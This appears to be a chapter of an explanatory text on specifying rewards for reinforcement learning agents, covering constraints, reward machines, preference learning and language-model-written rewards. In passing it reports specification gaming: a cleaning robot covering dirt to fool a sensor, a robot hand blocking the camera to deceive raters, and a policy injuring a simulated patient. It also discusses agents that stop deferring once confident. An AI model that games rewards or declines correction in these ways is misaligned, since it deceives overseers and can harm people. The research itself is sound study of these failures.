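AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with search, by training the network to predict the person's next action and the reward. Paired with a simulated builder on houses it had not been trained on, the assistant raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80% and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of the standard algorithm reduced them only to 191. Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

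This is far beyond what earlier assistance games could handle, but the assistant depends on a model of how people behave, and a poor model could make it unhelpful. The person in the game also knows exactly which house they want. An owner who hasn't decided how much the flowers matter can't show the robot through their actions, and may give a different answer every day if the robot asks at the gate.

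### When the agent is confident and wrong

All of these methods rely on the agent being uncertain about the right things. If the agent has a feature for flowers but encountered none in training, it stays unsure about their value and can be cautious or ask. If it has no such feature, and nothing else it observes distinguishes a flower bed from a lawn, it can't be unsure about the flowers and will cross the bed as confidently as a robot that takes its reward literally.

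Something similar happens if the prior rules out the truth. A robot that considers only values of *c* between 0 and 5 will value the short route at 11 or more and always prefer it, whatever the evidence. Mindermann and colleagues observed this in an experiment in which the intended reward depended on combinations of features. An agent that assumed each feature counted separately became very certain of its conclusions but had high regret in new environments. A designer who monitored only the agent's uncertainty would have thought it had learned the task.

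The model of the designer can be wrong too. In the garden where training included a flower bed, the robot crossed the bed because it assumed a skill of $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability that *c* = 30 is about 0.29, the short route is worth about 7.4, and the robot goes round. The written reward doesn't show which $\beta$ is right. The formula also treats mistakes as random and serious ones as unlikely. If three designers in ten instead leave the flowers out of the reward however much they matter, and the rest follow the formula with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability that *c* = 30 is about 0.32 and the robot again goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that designers make systematic errors, and leave better models of designers to future work. The habits of expert designers described earlier, such as judging each situation by itself, would be a good starting point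 for those models.

Repeated evidence makes this problem worse. If the designer writes a penalty of 0 for two gardens, both with a bed on the short route, Ratner and colleagues' method treats the two rewards as independent, so the probability that *c* = 30 falls from 11% to about 1.6%. But a designer who forgot the flowers once is likely to forget them again, in which case the second reward adds almost no evidence.

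Misplaced confidence can also stop the robot from asking. Asking at the gate lowers its reward by 1 but saves it 24 if *c* = 30. If the probability that *c* = 30 is *q*, asking saves 24*q* on average, so the robot stops asking once *q* is below about 4%. After one written penalty of 0 it would still ask, but after two it would cross the bed without asking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, called this the *problem of fully updated deference*. An agent that defers to people only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it thinks it has learned what they want.

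A robot that has learned correctly would be a nuisance if it still asked about the flowers on every delivery. The harm comes when the robot is mistaken and no longer asks the one person who could correct it. An owner who wants the robot to stop at the gate whatever it believes has to make that a separate requirement.

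## Stating requirements as constraints, priorities and tests

A designer who wants a robot to keep off the flowers, whatever else it has learned, can state that requirement separately from the reward. The reward then covers only the parts of the task that are a matter of degree, such as speed, and the designer states the rest as constraints, priorities or tests.

### Why penalty weights are hard to set

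In the garden, the trampling penalty has to exceed 6 because the detour takes 6 extra steps. A longer detour would need a larger penalty, so the designer has to know the garden well to choose the penalty. With several penalties, the right size for each can also depend on the others.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly this becomes unmanageable. The researchers trained agents on a navigation task like one a video game character might face. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward on every step that broke one of these rules. They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained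 a separate agent for every combination.

With only the marker rule, all seven agents met the requirement and many also did well at the task. With the lava rule added, 2 of 49 agents met both requirements and did well at the task. With all three rules, none of the 343 agents both met the requirements and solved the task. A finer search or longer training might have found a combination that worked, but each extra requirement would multiply the number of runs.

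A threshold is often easier to choose than a penalty. An owner may not know how many points to deduct for each second the agent spends in lava, but still be able to say that it should spend no more than 1% of its time there.

### Letting training find the penalty

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a reward and one or more *costs*, each with a limit. If $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ the expected total of cost $k$, and $d_k$ its limit, the problem is

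$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Roy and colleagues set each cost to 1 on steps where the agent does the behaviour being limited and 0 on all others. The average cost per step is then the share of time the agent spends on that behaviour, so the limit has an obvious meaning. With other kinds of cost, a sensible limit can be as hard to guess as a weight. Roy and colleagues cite a team that first had to train an agent without constraints to see what range its costs fell in.

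In the garden, let the cost be 1 for each run that tramples the bed, and let $p$ be the share of runs on which the robot takes the short route. Its average return is $10 + 6p$ and its average cost is $p$. With a limit of 0, the robot has to take the long route, and the owner doesn't have to choose *c*. If the owner lets the robot trample the bed in one run out of ten, the best policy takes the short route that often and returns 10.6 on average. No fixed penalty makes this policy uniquely best, because every mixture ties at a penalty of 6. The same was true of the earlier limit of half the runs, which violated the conditions for a single reward.

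Most algorithms for this problem do turn each limit into a penalty, but they adjust its size during training. They combine the reward and the costs into one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right)$$

Each *multiplier* $\lambda_k$ acts as the penalty for cost $k$. The agent trains on the reward minus these penalties, and from time to time the algorithm updates each multiplier:

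$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\left(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\right)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks while it is under.

Suppose the robot may cross in one run out of ten, $\eta$ is 1, the multiplier starts at 0, and the robot finds its best route after every update. At first it always crosses, so the multiplier rises by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 each time. After seven updates the multiplier is 6.3 and the robot goes round. The multiplier then falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 6, and the robot crosses again. Over a long period the robot crosses about one time in ten, as the owner asked, but at any moment its policy is either always to cross or never to. If the designer stopped training while the policy was to cross, the robot would cross the flowers on every run. Practical algorithms change the policy gradually,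 which can make these swings smaller.

The multiplier can also help the owner check the limit. It settles around 6 because the robot takes six extra steps to avoid each crossing that the limit rules out. An owner who couldn't have chosen *c* in advance may find it easier to say whether an intact flower bed is worth six extra steps. If it isn't, the limit is too strict.

Roy and colleagues' method handled single requirements well, but an agent given five at once learned to satisfy them all and never reached its goal. The five were the three earlier requirements, a speed limit, and staying on the ground most of the time. The researchers then added success as a sixth requirement, defined as reaching the goal in 99% of runs, and the agent met all six. It learned faster still when the success requirement's multiplier could also increase the weight of the main reward. The same method worked with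 four behavioural requirements on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, after up to 50 million steps of training.

The comparison with the grid searches isn't quite even, because the agents with five requirements trained for 10 million steps, while each agent in the searches trained for 3 million. But the search with three penalties used about a billion steps in total and found nothing. The method has settings of its own. When the researchers gave an agent the impossible requirement of never touching the ground, its multiplier grew until training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the weights on the reward and the requirements so that they added up to 1.

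### What a limit still permits

A limit on an average permits rare violations, which can be large. An agent allowed to spend 1% of its time in lava could spend one whole run in every hundred there. This may be acceptable for a game character but not for a car.

Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, bring the limit closer to what people usually mean by safety. Their cost is 1 when the agent breaks a safety requirement, which also ends the run, so the expected cost roughly equals the probability of failure. The designer only has to be able to recognise a violation. However, they discount the cost over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 10%, a robot certain to trample the flowers after 22 steps would still be within the limit, because $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.1.

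Learning the multiplier also requires the robot to violate the constraint. The robot in the example crossed the bed throughout the first seven updates, and the penalty grew only because of those crossings. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, but for training where they matter, Berducci and Grosu propose an algorithm that changes the policy only when existing data give high confidence that the change is safe.

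A constraint also covers only what the designer has listed. Suppose the robot may not touch the flowers, but a 6-step route crosses a newly sown lawn. That route returns 14 and the path around the lawn returns 10, so the robot will cross the lawn, because the constraint only protects the flowers.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an experiment that depends on a complete list of constraints. A robot moves around a 5×5 grid with four units of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or lay a rug over it, and a sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty. When Osei trained the robot to maximise the sensor's count, it covered two squares of dirt and delivered none to the bin. Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending a run while still carrying dirt. The retrained robot covered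 nothing and delivered two of the four units.

The penalty doesn't account for all of the improvement. The retrained robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and when an earlier version accidentally overwrote them, performance fell back towards the first robot's. Osei also fixed the multiplier at 2 instead of letting training adjust it, which makes it an ordinary penalty weight. The method was tested on only one layout.

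Osei proves that in this grid the gain in the sensor's count always equals the dirt delivered plus the total cost. For the retrained robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the cost of 1 must come from dirt that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes its policy as free of both tricks. The equation also guarantees that if a program stopped the robot before its cost exceeded *K*, the dirt delivered would fall short of the sensor's gain by at most *K*. This guarantee works only because Osei knew every way to improve the reading without cleaning. A robot that never moves also satisfies it, since both the dirt delivered and the sensor's gain are zero.

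### Requirements written in a formal language

Limits on rates are a poor way to express order, such as collecting the parcel before going to the door. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the work on constraints, concludes that no single way of specifying rewards suits every application. For tasks with several stages, many researchers use *temporal logic*, a family of formal languages for statements about sequences, with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". A formula is either true or false of a whole run.

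One way to turn such a requirement into a reward is a *reward machine*. This is a finite automaton, which has a few states and rules for moving between them when certain events happen, with a reward attached to each move. The task of ringing exactly one doorbell, which no Markov reward could express, needs only three states:

| Bells rung so far | If the robot rings | If the robot walks past |
|---|---|---|
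| None | +1, move to "one" | 0, stay |
| One | −1, move to "more than one" | 0, stay |
| More than one | 0, stay | 0, stay |

Without discounting, a run earns 1 if the robot rings exactly one bell and 0 otherwise. The agent observes the automaton's state along with its own position, so the reward is Markov again. Together these form the enlarged state described earlier, but the designer has to write down only the distinctions that matter. The same three automaton states are enough for a street of ten houses, where there are 1,024 possible combinations of ringing and walking past.

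In *SpectRL*, a language for reinforcement learning tasks, a designer builds requirements from four constructions: achieve a condition, ensure that another condition holds meanwhile, do one task and then another, or do either of two tasks. The garden's owner could write "achieve *at the parcel*, then achieve *at the door*, ensuring *off the flowers*". Software converts this into a graph with an edge from the start to the parcel and another from the parcel to the door. Each edge represents the task of reaching a region without leaving a safe area, and the agent tries to maximise the probability of satisfying the whole requirement.

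The owner gives no weights, but this formula leaves out speed, so a delivery that takes 1,000 steps satisfies it as well as one that takes 10. A SpectRL formula is also true or false of a single run, so it cannot directly require that the robot always be *able* to return to its charging point, which depends on what the robot could have done.

A formula can also be right and still be too coarse to learn from. If the target region includes a corner from which the agent can't escape, the agent may keep going there. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that looks for the edge where training fails and tries four repairs in turn:

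- It shrinks the target region to the part that the agent has reached, and removes places where runs went wrong from the safe area.
- It adds a waypoint in the middle of a long stretch.
- It restricts the starting region to places from which the agent has succeeded.
- It adds an alternative route through other regions in the graph.

In small tests, each designed around one kind of fault, the first repair raised the success rate from 15% to 85% in a set of rooms with a trap, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20% to 90% on a long journey. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to 60%. The repairs depend on some successful runs to copy. When Ambadkar and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, which spread its exploration over all the edges at once, some edges had no successes and AutoSpec couldn't repair them.

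Any run that satisfies AutoSpec's repaired formula provably satisfies the original too. The repair therefore keeps the designer's stated requirements, but if the original formula doesn't mention flowers, AutoSpec has no basis for adding them. The stated conditions can also be wrong. "Off the flowers" tests the robot's state, and if that test uses last year's map of the garden, the robot can satisfy the formula while standing in a new flower bed.

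### Ranking requirements instead of weighting them

Designers who can't give weights can often still rank requirements by importance. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) sorts requirements into three ranks. For a car on a track, *safety* means never hitting a wall, the *target* is to complete a lap, and *comfort* includes smooth steering and staying near the centre. The car should give up comfort, but never safety, to finish the lap.

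The main reward is 1 for reaching the target. To this the method adds a shaping bonus, the change in the potential

$$\Psi(s) = \sum_{\varphi}\left(\prod_{\varphi' \text{ ranked above } \varphi} r(\varphi', s)\right) r(\varphi, s)$$

where $r(\varphi, s)$ measures how well state $s$ meets requirement $\varphi$, from 0 to 1. Safety scores are always either 0 or 1. Suppose the robot should stay off the flowers (safety), reach the door (target) and hold the parcel level (comfort). Halfway to the door with a level parcel, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. If the parcel tips over completely, the potential is 1.5. On the flowers it is 0, however close the door is and however level the parcel.

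Stepping onto the bed therefore reduces the robot's reward by 2, but stepping off again would add the 2 back, as with any potential. Ending the run after a safety violation protects the flowers, because the robot then never collects the reward for arriving.

Berducci and colleagues compared this method with each environment's hand-written reward and with a weighted sum that gave safety the largest weight. The table shows how often the trained agents met both the safety and target requirements in tests.

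| Task | Hand-written reward | Weighted sum | Ranked requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a lap | 74% | 75% | 73% |
| Following another car | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72% | 91% | 91% |
| Two-legged walking, flat ground | 99% | 43% | 96% |
| Two-legged walking, obstacles | 29% | 3% | 85% |

Weighting the requirements worked as well as ranking them on two of the tasks, but far worse on walking. Even with safety ranked first, the walker broke its safety requirement in 15% of runs on the course with obstacles. The potential guides learning towards safe behaviour, but the method doesn't limit how often violations may occur.

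By the shaping theorem, the comfort terms shouldn't change which policy is best, but they did change how the agents behaved. In the driving task, they raised the share of time with smooth control from 32% to 70%. This may be partly because the proof covers undiscounted returns, while the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and a bonus that left this factor out. The agent then earns about 1% of the current potential as real reward at each step, including the part that comes from comfort. The comfort terms also kept the car below its maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above its minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%. Requirements of equal rank still conflict, and the designer hasn't specified which should take priority.

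### Passing tests instead of maximising a sum

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, Yu, Wu and Ke have the designer write two kinds of test, both applied to a whole run. *Pass-fail tests* define success, for example "the parcel arrived within 12 steps" and "the flowers are intact". *Indicative tests* return a number, such as the distance left to the door, and serve only to guide learning. The aim is a policy whose runs pass every pass-fail test rather than maximise a score, which is a form of satisficing with a separate pass mark for each measure.

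The algorithm still needs a reward to train on, and learns one by comparing pairs of runs. If both runs pass every test, they tie. Otherwise, the run that passes more tests wins. If the counts are equal, the algorithm goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, measuring difficulty by how rarely past runs passed each one, and the winner is the run that passes the first test on which the two differ. If they passed the same tests, it compares their results on the indicative tests. It then fits a score for whole runs to these comparisons and divides each run's score among its steps.

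In the garden, the long route passes both tests and the short route fails one, so the long route wins without a value for *c*. If the long route took 16 steps, each route would pass one test, and the route that passed the harder test would win. Early in training, the robot wanders and seldom arrives in time, so punctuality would count as harder and the short route would win. The choice would then depend on the robot's training record, even though the owner should be the one to make it.

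Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, including a two-legged one that should run fast while keeping its body upright and its torso high. The benchmark's reward weights height three times as heavily as uprightness, but an agent trained on it ran upright with its torso too low. The test-driven agent ran just as fast and met both posture requirements. Its movements were less steady, and it learned more slowly at first because it also had to learn its reward.

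The researchers built their tests from the quantities in the benchmark's reward, so they didn't have to work out what to measure. The experiment shows that pass marks can replace weights once the designer has a good list of measures. It is weaker evidence that a designer without such a list would find tests easier to write.

### Setting requirements before the reward

Safety engineers usually fix requirements before anyone builds the system. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) applies this practice in a six-stage process called AMLAS-RL. The first two stages set the safety requirements, and the third produces plans for training and testing, including a verification plan from an independent team. Engineers don't design the reward until the fourth stage. The process treats the reward as a sign of whether the agent is learning,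 but as little evidence of how it behaves. If the agent fails verification in the fifth stage, the engineers return to an earlier stage.

Their example is a delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before running out of energy, in at least 60% of missions. A study of possible hazards found that a total of about 20 steps inside unsafe zones could put the goods at serious risk, so the second requirement limits the vehicle to 20 such steps. This threshold has a better basis than most penalty weights because it comes from an analysis of what damages the goods.

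A constrained method could still apply the limit wrongly. If the engineers limit the average to 20 steps, the vehicle can meet the limit by staying out of the zones on half of its missions and spending 40 steps in them on the rest. To limit each mission, the engineers would have to keep a running count in the state, record one violation when the count passes 20, and decide what share of missions may have a violation.

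As worded, the third requirement applies the probability of 0.1 to the vehicle avoiding the obstacle rather than hitting it. Imrie and colleagues presumably mean that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision. A verification team reading the requirement literally could approve a vehicle that avoids the obstacle on only one mission in ten.

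## Obtaining the reward from human judgements and language models

Constraints, rankings and tests all require the designer to write the requirement down. Some designers can't do that but can recognise good behaviour when they see it. The garden's owner may not know what penalty or limit to set for trampled flowers but still be able to say easily which of two deliveries went better.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

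Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour. People can recognise a good backflip even though few could write a formula for one. According to OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 such judgements. Christiano and colleagues report that teaching behaviours like this took about an hour of a person's feedback.

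At first the agent acts at random. Every so often a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. The software uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that predicts how people would judge behaviour, and the agent trains on the reward model's output. As the agent improves, the person compares new clips, so the reward model also learns about behaviour that the early clips didn't show.

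Fitting the reward model requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $G(A)$ and $G(B)$ are the returns of two clips under the reward model, the probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G(A)}}{e^{\beta G(A)} + e^{\beta G(B)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the clip with the higher return. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the formula with $\beta$ = 1. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the *cross-entropy loss*, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

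Suppose the designer has fixed the rewards for delivery and for each step, so the reward model only has to learn *c*, the value of the flowers. The owner compares a clip of the short route across the bed with a clip of the long route, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Estimate of c | Return of short route | Return of long route | Predicted chance that the owner picks the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 35% |
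| 6 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 28 | −12 | 10 | 90% |

Training estimates *c* from the owner's choices between routes, so the owner never has to name a number. If the owner picks the long route, the loss is 1.04 at *c* = 0 and 0.11 at *c* = 28, so training raises the estimate. If the owner picks it in nine comparisons out of ten, the estimate settles at about 28. If the owner picks it every time, a larger *c* always fits better, and the estimate keeps growing until training stops.

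Usually nobody specifies any part of the reward beforehand, and a neural network has to learn the reward for each step from choices between whole clips. People can't check such a network by reading it, unlike the reward trees covered in the next section.

Each comparison is quick, but the time adds up. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons take about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, notes that the method needed thousands even for simple Atari games. Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce the number by asking only about clips for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Clarke found that the benefit depends on how many comparisons the task needs and how often the agent produces informative behaviour. If the robot tramples the bed in one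 run out of a hundred, only about 2% of random pairs will provide any information about the flowers.

### What comparisons leave open

More than one reward function may fit even an unlimited number of comparisons. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward, assuming that people choose exactly as the model of their choices predicts.

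If a person compares complete runs and makes mistakes in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes, their choices determine the reward except for two things. One is potential-based shaping that assigns the same potential to every starting state, which is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The other is the reward for anything the agent can't reach, such as the penalty for trampling flowers in a courtyard that has none. If the person can also compare fragments of runs, down to single steps, their choices determine the shaping too, and only the reward for impossible steps remains undetermined.

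A person who sometimes makes mistakes provides more information than one who never does. Two owners who never err, one with *c* = 8 and the other with *c* = 12, rank the possible runs in the same order: a short route that misses the flowers (16), the long route (10), a short route that tramples them (8 or 4), and no delivery (0). If the robot slips into the bed on 60% of its short trips, the short route is worth 11.2 to the first owner and 8.8 to the second. They therefore want different routes, but their comparisons don't show this. Owners who made Bradley–Terry mistakes would reveal the difference, because the second would pick the trampled delivery over the long route less often.

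Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity in most kinds of data does no harm if the agent then behaves optimally in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they only rank runs, and an agent facing chance events also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The owners could provide this information by comparing gambles, such as the long route against a short route with a 60% chance of trampling.

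Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations if the environment may change. Suppose a path beside the bed has a 10% chance of a slip, and an expert's behaviour shows that the average penalty for taking it is 3. The penalty could be 30 for each slip or 3 for each use of the path. If rain raises the chance of a slip to 50%, the average penalty is 15 in the first case and 3 in the second, but demonstrations on dry ground can't distinguish the two. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards learned from demonstrations can be almost unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. An owner can provide the missing information by comparing a run in which the agent slipped with one in which it didn't.

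### When people don't choose as the formula assumes

These results depend on the exact form of people's mistakes. In the garden, the owner picked the long route nine times out of ten, which gave an estimate of 28 because the designer had set $\beta$ to 0.1. With $\beta$ = 1, the same choices give 8.2. With either estimate, the robot goes round the bed when the long route takes 10 steps. If the long route takes 16 steps and the short one takes 4, the robot goes round with the higher estimate but crosses with the lower one, because 16 − 8.2 = 7.8, which is more than 4.

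If the reward model learns the whole reward, including the value of a delivery, a wrong $\beta$ only multiplies that reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. But people judge some things more reliably than others. An owner who spots every trampled flower but loses count of steps will make consistent choices about flowers and erratic ones about speed. Under the formula, erratic choices imply a weak preference, so the reward model will give speed too little weight.

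*B-Pref* acknowledges that ignoring such biases can lead to poor estimates of what people prefer. *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse's doctoral thesis, addresses the same problem for demonstrations. It argues that no simple model can capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour, and states exactly how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward is wrong.

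Some errors are systematic rather than random. If the flower bed is outside the camera's view, the owner will choose the short route every time, and further comparisons will make the reward model more confident that *c* is low. The robot hand described earlier, which placed itself between the object and the camera, exploited this kind of error.

### Comparing outcomes that never happened

Collecting clips requires running the agent, even when it behaves badly, which may be slow or dangerous. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) propose EARS, a method that learns a reward before anyone runs an agent. The designer provides a short description of the task, code listing what the agent can observe and, optionally, a statement of objectives. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss what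 people might care about, choose a few measurable features, write code for each and guess its likely range.

The software then generates outcomes by drawing a random total for each feature, and a person says which of two outcomes is better. In the garden, the choice might be between 40 steps with no tramplings and 10 steps with one. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, and the software chooses the pairs whose ranking varies most among the reward functions that fit the answers so far. It then uses the answers to fit a weight for each feature.

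Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward's ranking of 500 real runs matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one test, a language model read a very detailed description of an insulin reward that gives priority to health. The reward learned from the model's comparisons of invented outcomes scored 0.84, whereas a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.21. For a traffic reward based only on average speed, direct writing scored slightly higher, at 1.00 against 0.97. EARS also did worse than direct writing on the other traffic reward, which had a more realistic description.

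In another set of tests, the researchers used the true reward to simulate 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, and EARS again usually did better. But to apply the true reward to invented outcomes, they fitted a conversion rule to the same 500 runs they used for testing, which probably inflates these results. The tests with language model judges don't have this problem.

No human judged any of the invented outcomes, and many of them may be physically impossible. An owner might find it hard to compare two deliveries that no robot could make, and harder still to compare a thousand such pairs. The method does let the owner express a view on trampling flowers before a robot has trampled any, but only if the two language models included trampling as a feature.

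### Language models that write reward code

A designer can also describe the task in words and have a language model write the reward function. *Eureka*, which Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, repeats the following steps, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes them:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment's source code, without seeing any reward that came with the environment.
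2. It writes a batch of candidate reward functions in Python, each usually a weighted sum of several components.
3. The software trains a policy on each candidate.
4. It scores each policy with the benchmark's own measure of success and keeps the candidate whose policy did best.
5. It summarises how each component of that reward changed during training, and the language model uses the summary to write the next batch.

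In one Eureka run, the language model wrote eight candidate reward functions for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The best one produced a policy that pressed the button 89% of the time, while the worst produced a policy that never did. Eureka kept the best function and had the language model revise it.

Eureka automates the reward design problem that Singh and colleagues defined, with the benchmark's score as the fitness function. The designer conveys intent through both the description and the score, but Eureka selects candidates by the score alone. Suppose the garden's owner mentions the flowers in the description, and the score counts parcels delivered within 8 steps. The language model may well write some candidates with a large trampling penalty. Policies trained on those candidates take the 10-step route and score nothing, so Eureka discards the candidates.

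### A judge that watches the robot

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the benchmark score with scores from a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text. The system, RDA, first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a component for each subtask. After training, the model scores every subtask from 0 to 1 using recordings of each policy, and gives a written reason for each score. RDA keeps the reward function whose policy has the highest average score, then revises the subtasks and the code to fix the faults the model reported.

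In one task, a humanoid robot was instructed to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's robot threw the package to the target. An early version of RDA's robot leaned on the package with its torso, and the judge gave it 0.5 for placing both hands on the package. RDA then scaled the reward for pushing by the weaker hand's contact, so a robot using one hand or neither would earn nothing for moving the package. RDA's robot had already been getting the package to the target every time, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

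On four humanoid tasks, RDA's average score for following instructions was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, though Eureka reached the goal slightly more often. The scores were closer on 12 shorter tasks with a robot arm, at 0.95 for RDA and 0.87 for Eureka. Tests on two of the tasks suggest that most of RDA's advantage came from watching the recordings. Adding this step and reuse of the best earlier policy to Eureka raised its score from 0.31 to 0.82, and reuse accounted for only 0.04 of the increase.

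Another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, produced these scores for following instructions by rating five videos of each policy. RDA itself used GPT-5. The experiment therefore shows that a policy tuned to score well with one model also scored well with another from the same company, which is weaker evidence than approval from people. The instruction also spelled out much of the intended behaviour. HumanoidBench, the benchmark for the humanoid tasks, has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and "maintain contact" already rules out throwing. A judge that compares the video with the instruction would not help an owner who forgot to mention flowers.

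### What survives a fair comparison

Researchers have added many refinements to Eureka's loop, usually testing each on their own tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs these methods under the same conditions. It compares six of them on 21 tasks: ten with a robot arm, five simple movement tasks, four in which a robot assists a person, and two in which a humanoid walks or crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies in each search, and the sixth, CARD, trained 4.

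REvolve did best overall and was second only to RDA on the humanoid tasks. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines their members instead of revising only the best one. No other method was consistently ahead of the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than would be expected from the tenfold difference in training.

The researchers then switched on 30 design choices, one at a time, in up to three of the methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

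- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking candidates by whether their policies complete the task
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its work

Several choices made no clear difference, including adding advice on reward engineering, showing the language model the environment's source code, reporting on each component of the reward, and keeping a population of 16 candidates. With 30 comparisons at the 95% level, about one could look helpful by chance even if none were, so the list of four that appeared to help is less certain. The broader finding that most refinements don't carry over to new tasks is more certain.

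The researchers tried 24 combinations of changes to RDA on four tasks and arrived at two simple recipes. One ranks candidates using a vision-language judge, and the other uses the reward that came with the environment, called the *reference reward*. The two recipes came first and second, both overall and on the tasks not used for development.

More rounds of revision improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference reward. Over five rounds on the robot arm tasks, the distance to the reference fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the reference also barely predicted how well its policy did. These results fit Singh and colleagues' view that the best reward for training need not resemble the designer's objective. They also mean that a designer can't check a generated reward by comparing it with a trusted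 one.

### High scores and strange behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They used five-point scales to rate whether the robot completed the task and, for most clips, its *naturalness*, meaning whether it did the task in the way they expected. The table gives average completion on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the raters and the benchmark ranked the clips in the same order.

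| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple movement | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the humanoid tasks, nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward's target, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling. The researchers also hand-programmed two controllers, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned similar rewards, so the fault lies in the reference reward rather than in training. Because most of the methods had also used that reward to choose between candidates, their search selected for the same fault.

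On the assistive tasks, by contrast, raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did, because the robot seemed to reach the person and the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place. One policy for scratching an itch did well on the reference reward but at one point pressed the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. That is enough to cause severe pain, and neither a person nor a model could measure it from a video.

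This is a very small study. Both raters worked on the paper and knew its purpose, though not which method had produced each clip. They both rated completion for only 24 clips, with a correlation of 0.83, and naturalness for only 17, with a correlation of 0.54. The humanoid clips cover just two tasks. The study can show that a high score is compatible with absurd or harmful behaviour, since a few clear cases are enough, but not how often this happens.

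The two kinds of failure also differ in seriousness. A designer who only wants a package moved might accept an ugly walk, but no one who asks a robot to scratch an itch would accept an injured arm, even though they may never think to rule that out.

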